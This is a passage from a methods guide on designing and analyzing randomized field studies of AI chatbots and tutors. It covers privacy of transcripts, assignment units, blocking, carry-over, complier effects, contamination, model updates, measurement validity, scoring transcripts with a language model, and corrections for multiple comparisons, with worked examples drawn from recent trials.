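- **Count the need for help as a bad outcome.** This captures harm that staff prevented from getting worse.
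- **Estimate what would have happened without help.** This comes closest to the effect of an unsupervised chatbot, but depends on assumptions nobody can check.

Suppose a chatbot pushes 5 of 100 users into a crisis, and staff intervene with all 5 and help 4 recover. The final questionnaire will show only one person in crisis, so researchers should report the number of interventions alongside that result. For a fair count, staff must use the same threshold for intervening in every group and, if possible, not know which group a person is in. A control group without a chatbot can't trigger alerts by chatting, so for that comparison researchers should count only alerts from questionnaires that both groups answer.

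### Transcripts

A harmless conversation can still harm someone if the wrong person reads it later. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people writing freely may disclose more than they agreed to share. Someone who joins a study of shopping advice may mention a pregnancy she has told nobody about. In the persuasion experiment, the researchers could view transcripts on a dashboard. Summaries that participants brought from other assistants could contain conversation histories, so the data could include things they had written before the study began.

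Transcripts also describe people who never consented. A manager pastes in an employee's appraisal, or a daughter asks about her father's dementia. The employee and the father don't know the record exists, so they can't ask anyone to delete it.

Each way of protecting transcripts makes it harder for others to check the research:

| Method | Remaining risk | What other researchers can check |
|---|---|---|
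| Redaction: removing names and other identifying details | People may recognize the story | Most of the analysis, except what depends on the removed details |
| On-device processing: sending researchers only labels or counts | The labels may be sensitive | The statistics, but not whether the labels are right |
| Restricted access: keeping full transcripts in a secure system | Leaks, and misuse by people with access | Everything, if they get permission |
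| Deletion after analysis | Leaks before the deletion date | Only what the researchers saved, such as labels and code |

Redaction is the weakest protection for third parties. A phrase like "my sister, the only dentist in our village" makes her easy to identify even without her name. On-device processing protects third parties much better, but it conflicts with the duty to respond to emergencies, because staff can't judge an exchange they can't see. The device could send only the passages that trigger an alert, if participants agree to this beforehand. To check the labels, researchers could read a sample of chats from participants who agree, but the sample would have the same selection bias as donated data.

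For most field studies, restricted access with a fixed deletion date is the best compromise. It lets an outside team recheck the analysis before the transcripts are deleted. Software can redact names before research assistants read anything, and researchers can delete uploaded histories as soon as the AI assistant no longer needs them. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting participants change their data-sharing permissions during a long study. If someone withdraws a conversation after the analysis, nobody can reproduce the original result exactly, so researchers should set a cutoff date for withdrawals and tell participants about it at the start.

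## Assigning people to conditions and keeping the conditions apart

Researchers can assign conditions to single people, to whole classes or teams, or to stretches of time. The right unit depends mainly on how participants affect one another. In the eight-week persuasion experiment, Velez and colleagues assigned each person separately, which was reasonable because few of their 3,160 voters would ever meet. Classmates would soon pass on an AI tutor's explanations to one another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends matching the unit to how such spillovers spread.

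| Unit | Where it fits | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Task or session | Tools that help with one job and teach the user little | Whatever the person learns from the tool |
| Person | Private use, such as a personal assistant | Advice passed on to friends or colleagues |
| Class or team | Groups that share a teacher or manager | Habits of teachers who have both kinds of class |
| School or office | Tools that change how everyone works together | Little, but few studies can recruit enough schools |
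| Time period | Systems that everyone has to share | Effects that last into the next period |

Researchers can randomize units as small as a single session. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a trial in five British secondary schools in which researchers randomly chose, for each session, whether a human tutor wrote the messages or checked AI drafts. The same student could get both, so differences between students affected the comparison less. But a student who learned a trick from the AI in one session would still know it in a later session with a human tutor writing the messages.

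### What grouping costs

The sample-size factor for whole classes also shows how many separately assigned students a sample is worth. With m again the class size and ρ the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes:

effective number of students = actual number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 30 classes of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, so the 750 students provide about as much information as 220 independent ones. Doubling the size of every class would raise that only to about 250, while doubling the number of classes would raise it to about 440. A class of any size provides no more information than 1/ρ independent students, which is 10 here.

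Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) studied math classes in 12 secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly gave about half of the classes an AI tutor for two of their four weekly lessons. The tutor was Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that mostly responds with questions. The main analysis covers 1,423 students in 48 classes and has a standard error of 0.115 standard deviations. A simple comparison of about 300 individually assigned students would have been just as precise. If the researchers had ignored the fact that students were assigned by class, they might have reported a standard error less than half as large and been far too confident in their results.

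Researchers who assign classes also have to decide whether they want the effect on the average student or on the average class. A student-level estimate normally gives a 300-student lecture twenty times the weight of a 15-student seminar, while a class-level estimate can count them equally. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared classes that had AI tools designed by their instructors with control classes, and measured learning mostly with supervised exams on paper. The effect was 0.32 standard deviations at the student level and 0.26 at the class level. These results are too close to show whether class size mattered, but a university buying a tool for its big lectures would care more about the student-level estimate.

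### Blocking

A lottery can produce lopsided groups, especially when there are few units. Suppose researchers have four strong classes and four weak ones, and draw four of the eight to get an AI tutor. In nearly half of the 70 possible draws, at least three of the four chosen classes are of the same kind. The researchers can prevent this by blocking, which means grouping similar units into blocks and holding a separate lottery in each block. Here they would draw two of the strong classes and two of the weak ones.

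Velez and colleagues sorted participants into 158 blocks of 20 people who were similar in their opinion of basic income, their trust in the platform and their level of activity. Within each block, they randomly assigned nine people to the hidden instruction, seven to the control group and four to the single open conversation. They left out 36 people who didn't fit into a full block.

Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during students' existing daily remedial math sessions. They did not block by grade, and they happened to choose the higher grades more often. Those grades had more remedial students in the first year, so the treatment group was about 25% to 30% larger than the control group. The groups had similar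 starting math scores, so the imbalance probably did little harm.

Blocking doesn't guarantee balance on everything either. In Sierra Leone, the researchers blocked by school and grade, but the Gemini classes still started 0.17 standard deviations behind in math. They finished 0.22 ahead, a raw difference that was not statistically significant. Adjusting for the first test gave 0.26, and comparing each group's change over the trial gave 0.32. The preferred figure of 0.26 is sensible, but the spread shows how much a result from 48 classes can depend on how it is analyzed.

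### Switching conditions over time

Sometimes everyone in an office has to be in the same condition. For example, if an AI decides which customer each support agent talks to, all the agents share one queue. Researchers can switch the whole office between two versions of the AI, a day or a week at a time, in random order. Each period counts as one unit, so 40 days give at most 40 observations, however many customers call.

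The main danger in switching people between conditions is carry-over, when one condition still affects people after the switch to another. Suppose an assistant that coaches agents raises an office's output by 10 calls on days when it's on, and by 5 on the first day after it's turned off, because agents remember its advice. If the office alternates every day, each day without the assistant benefits from the day before, so the researchers find a difference of 5 calls instead of 10. If it alternates every five-day week, only one in five of the days without the assistant is affected, and they find a difference of 9. They can drop the first day after each switch and get the full 10, but only if the effect has gone by the second day.

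Some effects of using AI can last after people stop using it. The customer-support agents studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond kept part of their gains when their AI assistant broke down, because they had learned from it. Switching people back and forth between conditions is therefore a bad way to study a tutor over several weeks on the same material, but it can work for a single lesson. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Kestin and colleagues (2025), in which Harvard students took one physics lesson in class and another with an AI tutor, in random order. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, according to a test given immediately afterwards.

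Carry-over can also occur in a study that wasn't designed to alternate between conditions. In Tennessee the treated grades stayed the same for both years, but the students moved up a grade, so a quarter of the second year's control group had used the program the year before. Any lasting benefit would have made the second-year effect look smaller than it was.

### Three tutoring trials compared

The third trial in the table, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), assigned students individually. It gave about half of the 153 students in a course on mathematical proofs earlier access to a chatbot.

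| | Gemini in Sierra Leone | Khan Academy with Khanmigo in Tennessee | Chatbot in a proofs course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 48 classes | 53 grades in 18 schools | 153 students |
| Take-up | 69% of students reached the requested 12 hours | About 30 minutes of practice a week, but few chats | 59 of 75 students used it |
| Effect of assignment | 0.26 standard deviations in math | 0.02 in the first year, 0.08 in the second | −2.5 points on a midterm without AI |
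| 95% confidence interval | 0.03 to 0.49 | About 0.00 to 0.17 in the second year | −5.6 to 0.7 |

The effect in Sierra Leone looks three times as large as the one in Tennessee, but its interval is wide enough to include the Tennessee figure. The Sierra Leone gain also came entirely from the older of the two grades, where students gained about 0.35 standard deviations. The younger grade did slightly worse with Gemini.

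If the difference between the trials is real, it may be due to how students came to use the AI. In Sierra Leone, students worked with Gemini in pairs as the main activity of the lesson, and the teacher wrote the opening prompts. In Tennessee, for most of the trial, students had to open the tutor themselves. The median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains per hour were similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI, so they attribute the gains mainly to the structured practice.

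The control groups differed too. At 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, control students also practiced with some kind of math software. That trial compared one program with the usual mixture of worksheets, teaching and other programs, while the Sierra Leone trial compared Gemini with ordinary lessons.

In the proofs course, students with early access scored 2.6 points higher on homework, but no better on the midterm. Students in the course could talk to each other, so those with the chatbot may have shared its answers with the others, which would have shrunk the difference between the groups on both homework and the midterm.

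### The effect of being assigned and the effect of taking part

The effects in the table are intention-to-treat effects, meaning the effects of being assigned to a condition, whether or not people took it up. Researchers estimate them by comparing everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the control. Dropping people who never use the treatment can invalidate the comparison, even when there are many of them.

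In the Tennessee trial, comparing only the students still in the remedial sessions could have been misleading, because students left when their math improved. By the last term, 40% of the sample had left. If the program helped students leave, the treated students still in the sessions were increasingly those it had not helped. Oreopoulos and Low's analysis included the students who had left. When they tried excluding those students, the remaining treated students had significantly lower starting scores than the remaining control students.

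Researchers may still want to know what the treatment did for those who received it. The complier effect is the effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it. If assignment does nothing for anyone else, then:

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / rise in take-up caused by assignment

In the persuasion experiment, the average effect was 0.034 standard deviations, and assignment raised the share of people who encountered an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. The complier effect is therefore 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07. The standard error also roughly doubles, from 0.018 to 0.035, so the larger estimate is not stronger evidence of an effect.

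The calculation needs two assumptions beyond random assignment. The first is the exclusion restriction: assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment that researchers counted. Velez and colleagues counted conversations in which the assistant argued the assigned side. But some people saw only a hedged mention of basic income, and the instruction may also have affected the assistant's answers about taxes or automation. If such exposure moved the other 49% of people 0.02 standard deviations toward the assigned side, the complier effect would be (0.034 − 0.49 × 0.02) / 0.51, or about 0.05. If it annoyed them and moved them 0.02 away from that side, the complier effect would be about 0.09.

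The second assumption is monotonicity, which means that assignment to the treatment doesn't make anyone less likely to receive it. In some conversations about poverty, the ordinary assistant might have laid out all the arguments, while the one with the hidden instruction found no natural place to raise the argument and left it out. Someone in such a conversation would have seen the argument only if assigned to the control group. Such people were probably rare here, but they could be more common in a study that urges people to use a chatbot, if some participants resent being pushed.

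When researchers can't withhold a chatbot, they can invite a random half of the participants to try it, then divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in use. But if the invitation raises use by only 10 percentage points, dividing multiplies the difference in outcomes by 10, along with its standard error and any bias.

#### Larger numbers from the same result

In Tennessee, the second-year effect of assignment was 0.084 standard deviations. Treated students spent about 61% of their terms in the remedial sessions, and dividing the effect by that share gives 0.14 for a full year of participation. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, calls 0.14 "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*.

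That figure estimates what a student gains from staying for a whole year, assuming that students who leave keep none of their gains. If they keep some, the estimate is too high. It also leaves out the disappointing first year, and including both years lowers it to 0.09. A school district deciding whether to buy the program should start from the assignment effects, because its students will also come and go.

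Oreopoulos and Low also divided the effect by the number of chats with Khanmigo. This gave 0.04 standard deviations per additional weekly chat, which is implausibly large for conversations that averaged about four student messages. Assignment had given students half an hour of weekly practice as well, so the exclusion restriction clearly failed.

Google's estimate of the effect of reaching 12 hours with Gemini has a similar problem. The report puts the effect at 0.38 standard deviations, but it also estimates that each hour added 0.016, which comes to only 0.19 for 12 hours. The larger figure is calculated as if a student with 11 hours had gained nothing, and her gain is attributed to classmates who reached 12. Many of those classmates also did far more than 12 hours. The hourly figure is calculated as if every hour helps equally, which is doubtful too, but it's a better guide to what 12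 hours would do.

### Teachers and students who cross the line

Many teachers in Sierra Leone taught both Gemini classes and control classes. Google gave all of them the same training before the lottery and told them not to use Gemini outside the designated lessons. Each school had a monitor who looked for spillovers, and the monitors recorded only two incidents. In both, a control student sat in on part of a Gemini lesson.

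But the monitors usually stayed outside the classrooms, so they could easily have missed a change in how someone taught. In focus groups after the trial, teachers praised Gemini for showing them new ways to explain fractions and ratios. One used it to prepare lesson notes "almost every blessed day". A teacher who learned a better explanation of fractions from Gemini would very likely use it with her other class too.

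Spillovers could have made the effect look smaller or larger, although Google argues that they could only have made it look smaller. It would look smaller if good explanations reached the control classes. It would look larger if teachers spent more time preparing the Gemini lessons and neglected the others, or if control students lost heart. Teachers described control students pressing them for access. Assigning whole schools to conditions would have avoided most of this, but with only 12 schools the estimate would have been much less precise.

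Staff can also undo the assignment. One school in the Tennessee trial moved students between treated and control grades, so the researchers excluded it. When they later estimated which grades those students would have been in and included the school, the average effect per term barely changed, from 0.040 to 0.043.

### When the control group uses another chatbot

Paskov and colleagues interviewed their 16 experts in July and August 2025 and collected remedies as well as problems:

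| Remedy | What it prevents or reveals | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted laptops or blocked websites | AI use on those devices | People have phones, and the setting becomes less natural |
| Monitoring the control group's AI use | Who broke the rules, and how often | Intrusive, and blind to other devices |
| An amnesty at the end, when people can admit AI use without penalty | Use that monitoring missed | Depends on honesty |
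| Different schedules, or recruits from different places | Participants sharing advice | The groups may differ in other ways |
| A fixed model version | Changes to the treatment | Needs the company's cooperation |

Several experts also stressed giving participants reasons to follow the rules, instead of relying on catching people who break them. For example, researchers could promise control participants free access to the tool after the study.

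Some experts suggested removing people who break the rules, but this can distort the results more than the cheating does. Suppose a control group has 70 strong students who would score 70 without AI and 30 weak ones who would score 50, for an average of 64. The treatment group is identical except that AI adds 6 points, so it averages 70. If the 30 weak students in the control group secretly use a chatbot and the researchers remove them, the control group also averages 70, and the AI appears to have no effect.

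Researchers do better to keep everyone in the analysis and adjust for the cheating they know about. If the weak students' own chatbot also adds 6 points, the control group averages 65.8 and the gap is 4.2. Everyone in the treatment group used a chatbot, as did 30% of the control group, so the complier effect is 4.2 / 0.7, or 6 points. But if only 10 of the 30 cheaters admit it, the researchers divide by 0.9 and get 4.7. That much underreporting is likely, since far fewer Prolific workers admitted using ChatGPT on studies than the chat histories of a similar group suggested. An amnesty therefore works best when the researchers also have logs from at least some participants.

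### When the model changes

A model update is more likely to interrupt a study that lasts months than one that lasts an hour. The experts wanted companies to guarantee a fixed model version for the length of a study and to label every version clearly. Paskov and colleagues add that researchers could access old versions through a secure system, without a public release. Kelly and colleagues also recommend fixing the version. Researchers who run their own assistant must control their own changes as well. Velez and colleagues, for example, did not edit the hidden instruction once the eight weeks had begun.

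Sometimes it is better to let the AI model update during a study. Google did this in Sierra Leone because it wanted to know what happens when a class uses whatever Gemini offers at the time. Students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks, then Gemini 3.0 Pro for three weeks after the normal update on November 18, 2025. The comparison with control classes is still fair, but it can't show how much each model contributed.

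The transcripts don't show whether the update made Gemini ask more guiding questions, because teachers and students were learning to use the tool at the same time. The share of Gemini's messages that asked guiding questions rose from 64% in the first week to 79% in the week before the update, and was about 80% afterward. In Tennessee, Khan Academy changed the tutor in January 2026 so that it opened automatically during practice. Oreopoulos and Low compared messages before and after that date and found no detectable change in how often students wrote to the tutor.

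Researchers can also make the model version one of the conditions. *StudentBench* (2026) compares AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Within the AI condition, the researchers randomly assign students to different models without telling them which, and add new models as they appear. A study like this can outlast any one model, but students who join in the spring may be better prepared than those who joined in the winter. The cleanest comparison between an old and a new model therefore uses only students who joined while both were in the study. Each additional model also leaves fewer students for the others.

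### Facebook's emergency changes

A company can change the control condition too. In one experiment from the 2020 election study, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook users a chronological feed for three months and left others with the usual algorithm. Users with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Many readers took this to mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

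Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the algorithm had not been working as it normally did. Around the election, Facebook made emergency changes to it to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues showed that misinformation in algorithmic feeds then fell by about a quarter. Since the control group had those feeds, the changes made the algorithm look better than it usually was.

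Suppose that in a normal month both feeds contain 8 misleading posts per 1,000, and the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's rate to 6. The experiment would correctly show that the chronological feed contained a third more misinformation during those weeks, but this would not have been true in the spring, when both rates were 8.

The original team replied that it had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and had warned in the paper that results might differ in another period. This is a fair defense of the experiment, because random assignment still made the two groups comparable. But the critics were right about what readers would conclude. Few readers cared only about the feed of late 2020, and they couldn't learn from a general warning about timing that the company had deliberately altered the control condition.

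The same could happen in a trial that compares a friendlier chatbot with the standard one. If the company tightened the standard chatbot's safety rules after a scandal, the friendly version would look more dangerous than it had the week before. Researchers should get the company to promise in writing to report such changes and their dates. They can also send the same test questions to both versions every day and save the answers. If they survey participants several times, they can report the effects before and after the change separately.

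## Measuring what people do and how they fare

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. They completed 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed the tasks themselves and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

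In one trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and outside economists and machine learning researchers had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. Even after the trial, the developers thought AI had saved them 20%. By the trial's estimate, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 minutes without it, but a developer who thought AI had saved her 20% would say about 149.

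The slowdown METR measured in 2025 is out of date as a measure of productivity. METR's next experiment, which many developers declined to join, pointed to a speedup of uncertain size. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, has since estimated from Anthropic's code output that coding agents more than double what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, though others at METR disagree. The 2025 result is itself uncertain. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. The trial still matters mainly because it showed how far the developers' beliefs were from the measurements.

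### What people can and can't report

The developers were good at reporting how long each task took, and METR used those figures for its main result. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' own times and 25% by the length of the recordings. They could also tell long tasks from short ones in advance, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

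The developers misjudged the effect of AI, which nobody can observe on a single task. To say that AI saved 20% of the time, a developer has to imagine doing the same task without it. Some may have thought they were faster because the work took less effort. A few said that working with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Researchers should therefore ask participants about things they have observed, such as how long a task took or whom they talked to yesterday, and use random assignment to estimate the effect of AI.

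Without an experiment, researchers may have to ask people directly about AI's effect, and the answers can depend heavily on the wording. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on which of three wordings it used. Two of those wordings produced different answers, even though METR had designed them to produce roughly the same one.

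Gains in speed and value can differ for good reasons. A researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken her two days, but she would not have built it without AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

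### Questionnaires, logs and records

| Source | What it captures well | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional questionnaire | Feelings, beliefs and reasons | People forget, or give answers that make them look good |
| Experience sampling | Today's mood, company and activities | People skip it when they are busy, and frequent questions can change their habits |
| Usage logs | When people used a system, and how much | Other services are missing, and an open window can look like use |
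| Administrative records, such as grades or wages | Outcomes that institutions already track, even for people who leave the study | AI can change what the record means |

People's reports of how much they use phones and social media can differ widely from what their devices log. Parry and colleagues (2021) combined 106 estimates in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* and found a correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use. For scales of problematic use, such as phone addiction, the correlation with logged use was only 0.25.

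A correlation of 0.38 means that self-reports explain about 14% of the variation in logged use (0.38²). Suppose logged chatbot use has a correlation of 0.30 with loneliness. If people's reporting errors are unrelated to their loneliness, a researcher who relies on self-reported use will find a correlation of about 0.11 (0.30 × 0.38) and will need about seven times as many people to detect it as she would with logs. If lonely people also tend to overestimate their use, she may find a link even where none exists.

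When use is the outcome of an experiment, random errors in measuring it do less harm. They make the estimate less precise, but they are about equally common in both groups and mostly cancel out. Errors that are more common in one group do more harm because they can bias the estimate.

This may have happened in the AI deactivation study. Two weeks after the experiment, people who had given up AI for 14 days reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the control group (p < 0.001). But Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent when they looked at participants' ChatGPT records (p = 0.80). People who have just been paid to avoid AI may like to think of themselves as using it less.

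But the participants could still be right. The logs covered only ChatGPT, so they wouldn't show that someone had stopped using Gemini, and only 326 of the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey shared them. A p-value of 0.80 implies a standard error about four times as large as the estimate, so use could still have dropped by a fairly large amount. Researchers who expect this problem can collect logs from as many people as possible in both groups, then check whether one group misreports its use more than the other.

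Experience sampling reduces memory errors. In 11 short daily surveys, Zhao and colleagues asked participants how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socializing. People can answer these questions more easily about today than about the past month. But the answers are still self-reports, so participants who want to please the researchers can distort them.

Administrative records avoid both problems, but AI can change what a familiar measure indicates. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast task time when they could use AI. With so few developers, this could be chance (p = 0.16). Still, a manager who counted lines of code would have concluded that AI was helping, even though the tasks were taking longer. Kwa's estimate has the same weakness. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of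 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before.

### When a scale measures something else

Logs don't record loneliness or dependence, so researchers measure them with scales, which are sets of questions whose answers are added up or averaged. A scale is reliable if it gives similar scores when nothing has changed, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. To establish validity, researchers check that the questions cover the whole idea and that people answer them consistently. Scores should also agree with other measures of the same thing, differ from measures of related things such as depression, and predict how people behave.

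Mitchell and colleagues list dozens of scales that could be useful in long studies of chatbots. But researchers tested many of them on people who had never used a chatbot, and using one can change how people understand the questions. On Daniel Russell's widely used 1996 loneliness scale, people report how often they feel that there is no one they can turn to. A man who talks to a chatbot every night may answer "never" because he turns to the chatbot, and his score will improve even if he sees nobody.

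The full scale has 20 questions. If having a chatbot lowered the scores on two of them by one point each, and the standard deviation of the total score was 10, measured loneliness would fall by 0.2 standard deviations. That is twice the size of the effect of the two-week break from AI. The lower score may be right that the man feels less alone, but it is misleading if the researchers want to know about his relationships with people.

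Zhao and colleagues also used Russell's work to measure loneliness, but in their experiment this problem would have had the opposite effect. Anyone who had counted ChatGPT as someone to turn to should have appeared lonelier without it. The participants appeared less lonely, so this misunderstanding can't explain the result.

Dependence scales may transfer even less well. Those from research on addiction or internet use typically measure whether people feel uneasy without a product or use it more than they intended. A programmer whose employer expects her to use AI all day may agree that she couldn't manage without it, but she would say the same about her computer. Mitchell and colleagues describe newer scales made for chatbots, which cover compulsive use, unhealthy emotional attachment and behavioral dependency. These fit the subject better, but researchers have had little time to test whether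 high scores predict harm.

Researchers can test a dependence scale by including it in a deactivation study, which pays people to stop using a chatbot for a while. If the scale works, people with high scores should demand more money to stop, or use the chatbot more often when they have agreed not to. A cheaper check is to ask a few dozen chatbot users to think aloud as they answer the questions, which quickly shows who is thinking of a chatbot when they read the word "someone".

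Researchers should also report the effect on each question in an index. When the assistant built by Velez and colleagues argued that social media is good for mental health, most of the shift in a five-question index came from two questions about harm, while agreement that social media helps people stay connected barely moved. The index alone would not have shown that the assistant made people less worried about social media but did little to improve their view of its benefits.

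Measures of skill can fail in a similar way. Kelly and colleagues warn about outcomes that AI improves through fluency or length. If graders reward long, polished essays, students with a chatbot will get better marks even if they reason no better.

### Letting a model score the transcripts

Few teams can read hundreds of thousands of chats, so researchers often have a language model score them. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes in detail one such attempt, on 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff members who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026.

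GPT-4o first shortened each transcript but kept the changes to the code. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to produce the parts that worked. It was instructed to count failed work, abandoned work and agent setup as zero. To estimate how long each person had spent, the software counted the ten-minute windows in which they had typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time without AI by the estimated time spent gave time savings factors of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

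METR checked the model against 34 human estimates. The correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, but the model was typically off by a factor of two to three, and most of its estimates were too high. A correlation doesn't reveal this kind of bias, since a model that doubled every human estimate would correlate perfectly with them. The human estimates are also an unreliable standard, because they are guesses about how long work would have taken without AI, and the developers got a similar estimate wrong in 2025.

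METR treats the results as a rough upper limit, partly because people don't spend the whole day with a coding agent. Someone who is four times as productive for four hours and then sits in meetings for four hours is 2.5 times as productive over the day, since (4 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 2.5. Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and combined estimates from three models. Combining them reduces the effect of errors specific to one model, but not of a bias all three share.

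Automatic scoring is safer when it identifies something a reader could point to in the text. Velez and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether the assistant had argued its assigned side, and finalized the classifier before it scored any messages. To find participants who'd had an opening for basic income within a day of the final survey, they tried matching by keywords and by similarity of meaning. The effects among these participants were 0.099 and 0.120 standard deviations, so the choice of method made little difference.

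Inferring someone's state of mind is harder. Mitchell and colleagues consider scores that a model infers from text to be weak approximations that may not hold in other contexts. Experiments add a further problem, because the treatment changes the text. Suppose researchers compare a warm chatbot with a neutral one, and 10% of chats in both groups contain a user's emotional disclosure. A model finds 90% of these in both groups. But the warm chatbot's language confuses it, so it wrongly flags 6% of the remaining chats in that group and only 2% in the other:

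- warm chatbot: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.06 = 14.4%
- neutral chatbot: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%

The researchers would report that warmth makes people open up, when nothing of the kind had happened. Showing the model only the user's messages would help, although users also adapt their style to the chatbot. A proper check against human readers takes five steps:

1. Draw chats at random from every group, and add extra ones from rare categories.
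2. Have two people label each chat without knowing the group or the model's score.
3. Compare the two people with each other as well as with the model. If they often disagree, the category is too vague.
4. Report missed cases and false alarms separately for each group. Overall agreement can be misleading, because if 5% of chats are about loneliness, a model that never flags any will be right 95% of the time.
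5. Fix the model version and its instructions, then test them once on chats that nobody used to write the instructions.

### Participants who know about the study

People may act differently when they know researchers are watching. They may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. In METR's 2025 trial (Becker et al.), several developers said the study had sometimes led them to use AI when it didn't help. The researchers asked all the developers afterwards whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it or used it as much as possible, and the slowdown from AI did not clearly differ between these groups.

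Drug trials hide the treatment with a placebo, but people know whether they are talking to a chatbot. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested hiding each participant's condition from those who grade the work or analyze the data. This prevents biased grading but does not remove the effect of participants' expectations. A worker who tries harder because she believes in AI will probably do so in her real job too, so an employer would want to include that effect, while a researcher studying what the model itself contributed would want to exclude it.

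It is easier to hide the purpose of a study that compares two versions of a chatbot. Velez and colleagues placed their weekly question on basic income among questions about other policies, so it stood out less. The hidden arguments made participants only slightly more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them. The single open conversation raised agreement with that statement by 1.55 standard deviations compared with the chat about autumn. People in that group answered the final questions just after a conversation they had recognized as persuasion. Some may have changed their answers to be agreeable, and others may have resisted, so the effect of 0.36 standard deviations could be somewhat too high or too low.

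Researchers can measure how much demand effects matter by causing them on purpose. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did this in 11 standard experimental tasks by hinting to some participants that they expected high responses and to others that they expected low ones. Mild hints produced an average difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. That is small for most laboratory experiments, but larger than the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion or the effect on loneliness of two weeks without AI.

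Researchers can also take simpler precautions, such as asking participants before the debriefing what they think the study was about. If participants have agreed to be partly uninformed, researchers can repeat the main questions later in a survey that appears unrelated. They can also measure choices that require giving something up, such as donating money. If participants share their chat history, researchers can check whether their AI use changed when the study began. A jump in the first week that fades by the third suggests that people were reacting to being in a study, and is a good reason to wait a few weeks before starting the treatment.

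### Many outcomes, many false findings

A long study gives researchers many chances to find something that isn't there. Suppose a chatbot has no effect at all, and researchers run 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%

Field studies easily exceed 20 tests. Measuring ten outcomes in each of six surveys makes 60 tests, which would produce three false alarms on average, and analyzing men and women separately would add more tests. The tests are not independent, because people who are lonelier than average one week tend to be lonelier the next. This lowers the chance of at least one false alarm, but it also means that an accidental difference between the groups can persist for several surveys and look like a stable effect.

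Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Two others are less strict. Both sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its own threshold. Here is an example with five outcomes:

| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
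| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.019 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four of the five results are significant. With Bonferroni, which sets every threshold at 0.010, only the first result is significant. Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold, so it accepts two results. Like Bonferroni, it limits the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest p-value below its threshold and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values, four in this case. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results, and is a sensible choice for a long list of secondary outcomes.

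Researchers also have to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Zhao and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to most outcomes but left loneliness and emotional state uncorrected, because they had registered each as a separate prediction. That choice is defensible, but the loneliness result depends on it. The p-value was 0.028, and correcting for just those two tests with Holm's method would have raised it to 0.056, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

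### Preregistration and its exceptions

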